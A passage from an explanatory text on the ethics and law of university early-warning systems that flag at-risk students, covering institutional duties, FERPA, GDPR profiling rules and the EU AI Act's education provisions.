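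The university may still have a narrower duty to tell students what it has noticed, offer whatever help it has and find out whether that help works. Students can use a warning in ways that pass rates don't capture, for example by dropping a course before the refund deadline. But Slade (2016), in *Applications of Student Data in Higher Education*, cites the danger that students who learn they are at risk will withdraw when they would otherwise have finished.

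A shortage of staff makes the duty harder to fulfil. A university with time to phone only 150 of 272 students would know that the other 122 were at risk and do nothing for them. Scoring no one would avoid this embarrassment, but the same students would still fail, and the university would be choosing not to know. On the other hand, scoring students it cannot help invades their privacy for nothing. A sensible university would decide what help it can offer before it builds a model. It might phone the 150 and send the other 122 a message about their missed work, with the times of a drop-in class.

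Even a strong duty to help doesn't justify collecting every kind of data. If missed assignments and early marks identify nearly all the students whom the university can help, it has no good reason to track gym visits as well. The duty also doesn't override a student's refusal. If Maya says she doesn't want calls, her adviser has made the offer and doesn't need to do more.

### Student records in the United States

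The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education to get written consent before disclosing identifiable information from a student's education records. Parents hold the right to consent until the student turns 18 or enters college, when it passes to the student.

An early warning system can usually operate without such consent because of an exception for "school officials". An institution may share records with teachers and other staff who, by its own criteria, have a "legitimate educational interest" in them. It must publish these criteria in a yearly notice and use reasonable methods to limit each official's access. An adviser who supports Maya would almost certainly qualify.

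A software company can count as a school official too. It must do work for which the institution would otherwise use its own employees, and the institution must directly control how the company uses and maintains the records. The company may not use the records for other purposes or pass them on unless FERPA allows it.

FERPA mainly regulates the disclosure of student records and has few rules about analyzing them. It doesn't require a college to get students' consent before building a model from records it already holds, or to tell a student that it has flagged her. But a stored risk score is probably part of her education record if it identifies her, and the college would then have to show it to her within 45 days of her request. She could also ask the college to correct an inaccurate or misleading record, and have a hearing if it refused. She could use this right to fix a wrongly recorded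 absence, but it is much less clear that she could use it to challenge a forecast.

### Profiling under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the analysis of personal data as well as its disclosure. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, for instance to predict behaviour or reliability. Predicting whether a named student will fail fits this definition.

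Profiling needs a legal basis, but it doesn't have to be consent. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when a public authority is asking. A public university will therefore often rely on its public task, and a private one may rely on its legitimate interests. Either way, a student can object for reasons related to her own situation, and the university must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

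The GDPR also requires a university to collect data for specified purposes and bars it from processing them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The university must tell students before it puts their data to a new use. What CQUniversity did would be hard to justify under these rules, though a European university might argue that supporting students was compatible with its original reasons for collecting the data.

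Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent are exempt, but all of these exceptions require safeguards. A flag that leads an adviser to phone Maya probably falls outside Article 22, because the adviser decides what to do and a phone call does not significantly affect her. Automatically refusing her a scholarship because of her score would probably fall within it.

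Adding a human who always follows the score might not exempt a university from the EU's rule on automated decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. The court held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. The same reasoning could apply to a university office that rejects nearly every applicant with a red label.

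### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In education, these are:

- deciding admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer someone's learning
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or be able to access
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

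Predicting failure or dropout isn't on the list. A system that estimates a student's final mark and uses it to choose her exercises could well count as evaluating learning outcomes. A score that decides who must take a bridging course may count as assessing the level of education someone can access. There is a weaker case for including a system that only shows an adviser who has stopped logging in. A simple rule written by people, such as the Texas grade threshold, is probably not an AI system under the Act.

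Systems on the list are exempt from the high-risk rules if they only do minor or preparatory work, unless they profile people. So if at-risk prediction falls under one of the four uses, a university can't avoid the rules by arguing that an adviser makes the final decision.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A university that uses such a system must assign trained staff to oversee it and tell students when it makes or helps make decisions about them. Public universities must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. A student who is significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation.

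Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned using AI to infer students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also banned using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. The second ban would rule out some versions of the Pasco list.

The timetable for the high-risk rules is less settled. Under the Act as adopted, they apply to the uses listed above from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so universities should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date. Under the original text, the rules cover a system already in use by the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.
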